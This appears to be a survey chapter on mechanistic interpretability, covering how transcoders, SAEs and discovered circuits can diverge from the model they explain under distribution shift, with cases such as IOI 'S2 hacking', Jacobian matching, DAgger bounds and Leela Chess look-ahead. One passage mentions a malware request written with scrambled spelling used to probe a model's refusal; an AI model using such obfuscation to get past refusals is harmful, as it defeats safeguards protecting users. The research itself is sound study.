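The same researchers trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with up to three levels of nesting. For characters that the full model predicted correctly, they counted how often the prediction stayed the same when they projected a single attention head. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also contains clues about which bracket comes next.

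The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function than for whitespace and keywords. One head that stood out seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The copying mechanism apparently uses more dimensions on unfamiliar code than on Java.

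A broader fitting sample might prevent this divergence if the original sample lacked the relevant variation, such as deeper nesting. However, SVD would still drop a feature that is present in the sample but accounts for little of the variance, for instance because it was rare in the model's training data. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger divergences.

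### A transcoder that memorises what the model does not

A transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong computation. A replacement component is mechanistically faithful if it produces its output in the same way as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of a transcoder that is not mechanistically faithful.

The layer to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

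|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. Most numbers in the training inputs are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the features one would hope for, one for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that in one experiment it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

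p · ReLU(w·(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − b)

which is active on p and outputs p. The sparsity penalty explains why. The faithful solution needs three active features to handle p, and the new one needs only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, this reduces the average number of active features by 0.1. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also rotated so that they were no longer active on p. Whether such a feature formed depended on the product of two things, how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. The original layer has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model did not.

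An example with invented weights shows how this could mislead elsewhere. The inputs are all zero or positive, and the true layer copies them. The memorising feature is ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2), and the rotated feature for the first number is ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − x_3), with the other two built the same way. This transcoder is exactly right on p and whenever only one of the three numbers is nonzero, but it turns (0.9, 0.8, 0) into (0.1, 0, 0). If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, fewer than 1% of ordinary training inputs have two or more of the first three numbers nonzero, so the average error on d stays small. The error would be large on a target distribution where those numbers are often nonzero together.

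The explanation is also wrong on p itself. When the first number is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the true layer returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A researcher reading the transcoder's features would conclude that the three outputs depend on one another.

Olah asked readers to treat this informal note like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all its claims. The note shows that the failure can happen in a very simple setting, but not how often it happens in transcoders for real models.

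### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The last example, where one number was lowered, suggests a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so it shows how the outputs would respond to small changes in the inputs. On p, the true Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. With the invented weights, the transcoder's Jacobian has ones in all nine places, so six derivatives are wrong even though the outputs agree.

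Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In the example it equals 6 on p, and it would be 0 for the faithful solution. Computing whole Jacobians is very expensive in a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP·v − J_T·v‖², which is proportional to the full penalty on average and cheap to compute. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

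The approach has a deeper justification for a single ReLU layer, whose Jacobian on a given input is a sum with one term for each active neuron. Each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. The Jacobians across many inputs therefore reveal both the weights and which neurons are active together, regardless of how the neurons are ordered or scaled.

But a transcoder can partly get around the Jacobian-matching penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, yet they have large derivatives. A sparsity penalty closer to a simple count of active features helps. A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small terms for those other concepts, and Olah regards these terms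 as an artefact that a good explanation should leave out. The Jacobian penalty is also still an average over d. It constrains the fit at and immediately around each training input, but the fit on inputs far from all of them is as unconstrained as before. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders with an alternative whose sparse units are whole linear transformations. On an 18-layer language model, the alternative's Jacobian matched the MLP's true Jacobian substantially better than the transcoders' did, and larger transcoders seemed to match it less well. Part of the reason is that a transcoder's Jacobian cannot have a higher rank than its number of active features, while the MLP's can.

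*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored about 0.05. The others were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features recurred, and roughly half of these were copies of neurons.

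Low reconstruction error was also a poor guide to how well a replacement preserves the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction. This reproduced the MLP's activations less accurately than transcoders did, but the model's predictions more accurately. They measured Jacobians mostly on English text and did not test larger interventions. If Olah is right about shared neurons, even an ideal transcoder would score below 1. Still, with a score of 0.3, a transcoder could respond quite differently from the MLP when its input changes.

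*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a model built so that the vectors each MLP adds to its output are known. Transcoders recovered those vectors better than SAEs did, with a cosine similarity 53% higher on average.

### How far the mechanisms can diverge

A transcoder has less freedom than a network trained only to match the model's final answers, because it has to predict each layer's true output using a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this with sorting algorithms. Many produce the same sorted list, but two that also have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. This is a good reason to expect large divergences to be less common than the toy model might suggest, though the toy transcoder also replaced a single layer.

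The restriction is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a two-layer network that computes a Boolean function of four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer determines whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the second layer checks that both are true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder still reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but it computed the final answer directly from the inputs, without using any second-layer features. Its training data contained all 16 possible inputs, so comparing outputs on them could not have exposed the missing step. Such a circuit would mislead anyone using it to predict the effect of editing the first layer.

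Preliminary evidence points to the same problem in language models. When Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software licence, ordinary transcoders suggest that the model combines general grammatical features with some memorisation, whereas a cross-layer transcoder suggests memorisation alone. The true mechanism is unknown, so either account could be wrong.

### Transcoders on unfamiliar inputs

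When transcoders replace every MLP in a model, they receive inputs unlike their training data even on ordinary text, because earlier transcoders have distorted the activations each one receives. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with a cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, and the most likely next token stayed the same in about 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

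To explain a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and add an error term to each layer to correct what the transcoder got wrong there. They then build an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence one another and the output. The local model matches the original exactly, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, it does so only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it provides no evidence about other prompts.

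Large error terms can reveal where a simplified component fails. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. On the scrambled words, nearly every node in the graph was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure was visible, and it occurred on the kind of input that matters for safety. They also warn that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution could still have learned a different function and go wrong elsewhere, which would be harder to notice. They hope that training on broad data and matching every layer reduce this risk, and they check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. One layer after a perturbation, the responses of the original and replacement models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew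 considerably over later layers.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found a similar warning sign in SAEs. Inputs unlike the training data, such as text with random typos, activated more features than normal text and often had a larger reconstruction error. Users could treat a sudden rise in either as a reason not to trust the explanation on that input, but because the pattern does not always hold, this check will miss some unfamiliar inputs.

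Replacement models can also stay accurate on specialised prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoders on prompts from the stages of an AI agent's memory system, using 50 prompts per stage. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% in *Circuit Tracing*, because the models, transcoders and choice of tokens all differed.

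The data used to fit an SAE also affects which features it learns. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the model's own generated text and on other datasets, then measured how many features recurred in a second run from a different random starting point. For Pythia 2.8B, which has had no instruction tuning, 29% recurred with the model's own text and 13% to 22% with instruction datasets. But ordinary web text usually did at least as well as the model's own text on this measure, so fitting on the model's outputs is not a general solution.

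*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation that covers both SAEs and transcoders. Activations tend to concentrate in a limited number of directions, and a transcoder's output directions line up with the ones active on its training data. When the inputs change, the active directions rotate. If the activations lay along a single direction and new inputs rotated it by 30 degrees, the old direction would miss 25% of their squared length (sin² 30°).

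For r directions, let M_d be the average of h·hᵀ over d, where h is the activation vector that the transcoder has to predict, and let M_q be the same average over q. The distance Δ between the two sets of active directions then satisfies

Δ ≤ (2/γ) · ‖M_q − M_d‖

where γ is the gap between the r-th and the next largest eigenvalue of M_d. If these averages barely change and γ is large, the active directions cannot have rotated far. If γ is small, the r-th direction is nearly tied with the next one, and even a slight shift may swap them. Computing the bound takes only activations from both distributions, with no labels. However, it limits the rotation, not the disagreement in the model's answers, and a direction with little squared length can still determine an answer.

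Lim and colleagues use the same idea to repair a transcoder or SAE. They rotate its output directions to fit the new activations and then refit them, without changing which features are active or how strongly. Across several language models, this matched or outperformed retraining on the new data in tests that ablate features. But each feature now writes in a different direction, so its old description may no longer be accurate. The repair also requires activations from q, so nobody can apply it to states they have not yet collected.

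## Testing one circuit on changed inputs for the same task

If researchers can write or collect prompts from the target distribution, they can run an existing circuit on them and see whether it still matches the model. A cross-condition transfer test does this for several versions of a task, called conditions. Researchers find one circuit on each condition and then run every circuit on every condition. They compare both the circuits' outputs and their lists of edges, because either comparison alone can mislead.

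A low score on a new condition is not necessarily a failure of transfer, since some conditions are harder than others to explain with a small circuit. The fair comparison is with the circuit found on the new condition itself. Rai and colleagues therefore measured the shortfall

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where C_i is the circuit found on condition i, and f(C_i, D_j) is its faithfulness on test prompts from condition j. They counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the variation they got from resampling the test prompts.

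One study used 32 versions of four tasks, varying the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, transfer worked in only one direction, and in 7 it failed in both. One-way transfer could mean that one version uses everything the other does and something more, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. Comparing the circuits' edge lists would not have distinguished one-way from two-way transfer, because the median Jaccard index was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for two-way pairs. It was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions.

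*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives a more favourable example. Its subject–verb agreement circuit also worked on new words, and the circuit's activations could mostly be swapped between sentence templates. However, the circuit did not carry over to prompts with an extra adverb before the verb. Activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others.

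A circuit can score well on every condition even if the model uses different mechanisms for them. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found on each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 55% appeared in the box circuit only, 15% in the addition circuit only, and 28% in both. Adding target prompts to the discovery set and rerunning the search may therefore produce a circuit that scores well on both kinds of prompt without revealing that the model handles them differently.

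### How a circuit can beat its own model

Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on prompts where its three-step algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts repeat both names by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have none left to output. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times and John's twice. GPT-2 small still scored "Mary" above "John" on both variants, though by a smaller margin than on the base prompts. The margin was larger in the original circuit than in the full model.

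| Prompts | Original circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Rediscovered circuit's logit difference | Original circuit's faithfulness (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | – | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.621 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 0.974 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the extra performance to the ablation and named the effect S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject (here "John").

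1. In the base prompts only the subject's name repeats. The original circuit therefore includes the path from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads, but no such path from other positions.
2. On a DoubleIO prompt, the full model detects both repetitions. Head 3.0 (head 0 in layer 3), a duplicate token head, responds about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".
3. Ablating everything outside the circuit erases the signal that "Mary" repeats and keeps the signal that "John" does.
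4. The one-sided signal passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 to S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".
5. Head 8.6 therefore steers the name mover heads away from "John", and they copy "Mary".

In effect, the ablation gives the circuit, but not the full model, information about which repeated name to discard. This shortcut doesn't show on base prompts, because they contain only one repeated name.

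A faithfulness score of 2.586 therefore means that the circuit predicts the model's behaviour poorly. The circuit's logit difference of 3.174 would give "John" about 4% of the probability that the two names share, while the model's actual difference of 1.227 gives it about 23%. Someone who used the circuit to forecast the model's behaviour on TripleIO prompts would greatly underestimate the risk of a wrong answer. The disagreement l(s) would detect this error even though the circuit's answer is better, but the shortfall Δ would not, because it is negative when a circuit overshoots and the transfer counts as successful.

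Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the two variants. Both contained all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. The DoubleIO circuit had 10 additional edges and the TripleIO circuit had 20, for edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The additional edges carry the information that "Mary" also repeats, which the ablation used to test the old circuit had erased. Part of the search started from the original circuit, which could favour reuse, but the researchers also measured the effects of every attention head in the model and found that the same heads were the important ones.

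The new circuits do not fully match the model either. On TripleIO, the gap between circuit and model shrank from 1.95 to 0.25. On DoubleIO, the old circuit overshot by 0.60 and the new one undershot by 0.50, so the new one was hardly closer on average. The new DoubleIO circuit did, however, reproduce a pattern that the three-step algorithm does not explain. The model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first in the prompt and 1.2 when the wrong name did, and the circuit's were about 2.5 and 0.9. Nainani and colleagues attribute the pattern to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

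The heads in the IOI circuit and their roles carried over to the new prompts, so researchers can rely on the old circuit to decide which parts of GPT-2 small to study. The exact set of edges did not carry over, and neither did the explanation that the model discards every repeated name. To predict how confident the model will be, or how often it will be wrong, researchers also need those parts to be right.

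### Matching the model's mistakes

A circuit can be more accurate than its model even on the prompts used to find it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, divided ordinary IOI prompts by whether GPT-2 small answered correctly. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The original 26-head circuit, run with averages in place of the rest of the model, agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are so rare, overall agreement was still about 98.8%, and the circuit's faithfulness by average logit difference was 0.956. Three automatically discovered circuits, fitted to the model's full output distribution rather than to the right answers, reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors.

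The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce had identifiable causes. Zhang and colleagues added back 63 omitted combinations of head and token position, chosen because they recovered errors. On 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit typically reproduced about 29% of the errors. The researchers then changed the information that the added heads took from the object in the sentence, for instance by replacing "bone" with "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object therefore helps determine when the model fails, although it has no role in the three-step algorithm.

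The rarity of errors explains part of the problem, because pruning by average effect drops any component with rare effects. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight during an ACDC search, the share of reproduced errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, although agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. But a gap between correct answers and errors also appeared where errors were common. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the discovery prompts, and a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

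Near-ties are another cause, since models often choose a wrong answer by only a small margin. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions narrowed and one reversed, but the gaps on IOI remained. Circuits often reproduce errors less reliably than correct answers, but not always. A circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

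### Different edges, same computation

Comparing edge lists can also make circuits look different when they hardly are. In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in proportion to how common each word is. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

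The edge lists differed a great deal. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. Nearly all of the difference would therefore have appeared without any change in word frequency, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Across the five models, the gap between these two averages ranged from 0.013 to 0.032.

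Redundancy can produce such differences. Suppose a model's copying mechanism needs 20 particular edges and has 20 further steps that either of two edges can perform. A pruning algorithm needs only one edge from each of the 20 pairs, so there are 2^20, or about a million, equally good circuits with 40 edges each. If the choice within each pair is random, two such circuits will share about 30 edges and have a Jaccard index of about 0.6, although they describe the same mechanism. A small change in the discovery prompts can change which edge the algorithm keeps. In the Pythia models, most of the edges found for only one condition scored close to or below the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit of the same size on a separate measure of importance.

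Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these edges had effects specific to their own condition. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the added edges' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain was general. In the smallest model, 81% was general. The small advantage on the edges' own condition disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also made most of the circuits nearly useless, which left little to compare.

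In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, as one would expect if different runs keep different members of redundant pairs. The shared core that recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters was larger because it included all edges found in at least three of the five conditions.

The researchers also compared the bands without using circuits. They took the model's internal state at the final position on one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

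A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether the model has to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They kept six models in which direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore tell apart mechanisms that use separate components, but it is less certain that they could do so for mechanisms that mostly share components.

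Even with a shared mechanism, a circuit found on one word-frequency band could do badly on another. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. The full model was at least 92.9% accurate in every band. The rare-word circuits probably transferred better because they were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. The broad transfer of the edges is good evidence that the model processes rare and common words in the same way, but a researcher who used a common-word circuit to predict the model's behavior on rare words would still have been wrong on many prompts.

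### Scoring edges or whole components

The broad transfer could have looked trivial under a more lenient score, such as source-level scoring. Edge-level scoring keeps only the circuit's edges and ablates all the others. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. If a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes three of those edges, source-level scoring also keeps the other 97.

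Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions at both the source level and the edge level. Source-level accuracy was 0.22 higher than edge-level accuracy in the smallest model and 0.85 higher in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was about 0.12. Source-level scoring thus made a seriously incomplete set of edges look almost perfect. It can also mislead in transfer tests, because restoring the unlisted edges can make a circuit succeed on a new condition for reasons that the listed edges don't explain.

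In S2 hacking, the ten edges missing from the original circuit on DoubleIO prompts feed heads that the circuit already contains, but at a different token position. A test that kept those heads' connections at every position would probably restore the missing information and hide the problem. The Pythia experiment has the same limitation because it kept or removed each edge at all positions at once. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test might not detect this. A separate check found that the bands did differ in this way, but only very slightly.

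### Prompts that fall into families

Finding the same attention heads in two circuits does not prove that the circuits use the same mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it identifies the earlier components that made the head attend to a particular word, and the direction in which each of them wrote. It then does the same for those earlier components. The method takes a single run of the model and uses no corrupted prompts, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of stand-in values.

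In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to whether the subject or the indirect object came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the wording of the sentence templates. If the circuits differed only because of random choices between redundant edges, they would not form such clear groups. The standard IOI dataset contains both name orders, so a circuit found by averaging over it combines the two groups.

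GPT-2 small used many of the same heads whether the indirect object came first or second, including name mover head 9.9, but the information that directed this head's attention was quite different. When the indirect object came second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9's attention depended on that mark. When the indirect object came first, its attention depended on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. They did not run circuits from one group of prompts on the other, so their results show that the processing differed but not how much the difference would affect a circuit's predictions.

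A multilingual model also used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to each language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this comparison covers only six pairs of languages.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They calculate every edge's attribution score on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other's prompts, the clustering mostly separated the two versions. In the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits found on random groups of prompts. Clustering can therefore help find large differences within d, but it cannot find a family of prompts that d does not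 contain.

Overlap can be informative when the model's own performance changes between conditions. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP units with the highest attribution scores. The average Jaccard index with the digit format was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, the same order as the accuracies. (Two random selections of this size would have an index of about 0.005.)

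The link also held for individual problems. When a sum written in words hardly engaged the units that a model used for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but far from certain. Low engagement could therefore serve as a warning that a model's ability with digits has not carried over to words, and it can be measured without knowing the right answers. However, in the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared predictors, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted errors at least as well. They also note that a model can engage the same units for two formats without using the same procedure.

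### Widening a toy circuit's inputs by degrees

Most of these experiments compare a few conditions that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can also widen the range of inputs step by step to see whether this eventually singles out the right circuit. In 2026, researchers tried this with a tiny XOR network like the one Méloux and colleagues had searched exhaustively. They trained it with some noise added to the inputs, and again several circuits gave the right answer on all four basic inputs.

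They first tested these circuits on noisy versions of the four inputs. All the circuits began to disagree with the model, but the noise did not clearly show which of the best two was better. Next they tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). The best two circuits still performed about equally well.

They then repeated the experiment with a network trained on almost noise-free inputs. Its best circuits agreed on the four basic inputs but gave very different outputs on others. One circuit did better under noise and another did better on the distant inputs, so their ranking depended on the test. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise. The researchers suggest that the difference between the two networks' circuits comes from training. Training with noise had made the first network approximate the correct boundary between the two answers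 over a wider area, and its circuits stayed fairly close to that boundary too. The second network had learned the correct answers only at four points, so agreement there was weak evidence of agreement on other inputs.

The researchers tested the first network's two best circuits by changing activations inside the network. When they altered neurons that a circuit shared with the full network, keeping the values within their normal range, one circuit tracked the network's response a little better than the other. Altering neurons outside the circuits had little effect on the network's output as long as the values stayed within their normal range. When the researchers pushed those neurons to extreme values, the output changed and neither circuit accounted for the change.

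## States from the model's own play and states selected by researchers

Researchers also call a policy's state distribution d_π its state occupancy, because it gives the share of time steps that the policy spends in each state. Multiplying d_π(s) by the number of steps T gives the expected number of visits to s in one trajectory. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that when the environment is complex and unknown, we can't compute this distribution and can only sample from it by running the policy.

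On-policy states are the right sample for studying the model's ordinary use, because each kind of state appears as often as it does in practice. But positions from the same game resemble one another, so 100 games of 60 moves provide less information than 6,000 independent positions.

A competent policy also rarely reaches the states that follow its own mistakes. Suppose a chess network blunders on one move in 1,000 and makes 40 moves per game. Only about 2% of its positions then come after a blunder. A circuit that matches the network on every position before a blunder, but on only half of the positions afterwards, would still match it on about 99% of all positions. If the network improved to one blunder in 100,000 moves, only about 0.02% of positions would come after a blunder, and the same defect would be almost impossible to detect from ordinary games.

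### When the circuit chooses the actions

Researchers can let the full model play and use the circuit to predict the model's next action at each state. A wrong prediction has no effect on the next state. If the circuit picks a different action on a fraction ε of the model's states, it makes Tε wrong predictions on average in a trajectory of T steps. Researchers can also let the circuit play by itself and treat its trajectory as a forecast of the model's. A single wrong action can then lead to states that the model would never have reached, where nobody has tested the circuit.

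The same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains a policy (the learner) to copy another policy (the expert). Here the expert is the full model, and the learner is the circuit or another surrogate, a simpler policy that stands in for the model. Suppose for simplicity that both policies are deterministic and that each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1.

1. Until their first disagreement, the surrogate and the model choose the same actions, so the surrogate is still on states that the model visits.
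2. The chance that they disagree at some point in T steps is therefore at most Tε.
3. After that, the surrogate may do badly on every remaining step, which adds a cost of at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T.

In symbols, if J is the expected total cost of a trajectory, π* the model and π the surrogate,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the surrogate makes 0.1 wrong predictions per trajectory when the model plays, but the extra cost can reach 10 when the surrogate plays. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises these numbers to 0.2 and 40. Ross and Bagnell had already constructed problems where the cost grows with the square of T. This is a worst case, and the extra cost is lower in many environments.

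A better bound is available if we measure the error on the states that the surrogate itself reaches. Call this error ε′. Ross and colleagues show that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only linearly with T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

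Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on states of this kind.

1. Let the expert play, and train a policy to copy its actions.
2. Let the new policy play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Find out what the expert would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

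With enough rounds, at least one of these policies has an error on its own states close to ε_N, the average error of the best single policy in the learner's class on all the states collected. Step 3 is a lot of work for a human expert, but when the expert is a neural network, it takes only one forward pass per state. The harder problem for circuits is that if no small circuit matches the model on all the collected states, ε_N stays high however many rounds one runs.

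VIPER, a method for turning a neural policy into a decision tree, uses the same loop but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. This is sensible if the tree has to play well, but it is a weakness if the tree is meant to explain the network, because a tree can get the same reward while choosing different actions from the network wherever the choice hardly matters. The bound also doesn't cover states that the tree doesn't reach in its usual environment, such as Go positions that an opponent builds to exploit a network.

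Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner that sees only the expert's own states can avoid a shortfall that grows quadratically with task length T. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert, the shortfall after training on n trajectories grows in proportion to T/n, rather than T²/n as in earlier analyses. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall, scaled for task length, did not grow with T.

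This result is less reassuring for circuits. A circuit that leaves out most of the network usually can't reproduce it exactly, so the basic guarantee does not apply. Many language models also sample their tokens at random, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable for random experts in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to a small u. Their theorem is also about how well a learner can do with a given amount of data, so someone who knows only that a circuit disagrees with the model on 0.1% of the model's states still has no better general bound than T²ε.

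### Chess puzzles that the network solved

Searching ordinary play for a computation that the model uses only occasionally is inefficient, so researchers often select states where they expect to find it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They studied only the network, a 15-layer transformer that takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can patch the activations of a single square.

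They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each had one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's moves separately. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded the ones that Leela itself failed to solve, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right line internally. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

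On these puzzles, they found three kinds of evidence that Leela represents the third move of the line (its own second move) and uses it to choose the first move.

- They replaced the activations on the square where the third move lands with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10 this lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
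- One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- A simple probe, trained to read the third move from the activations, was right 92% of the time.

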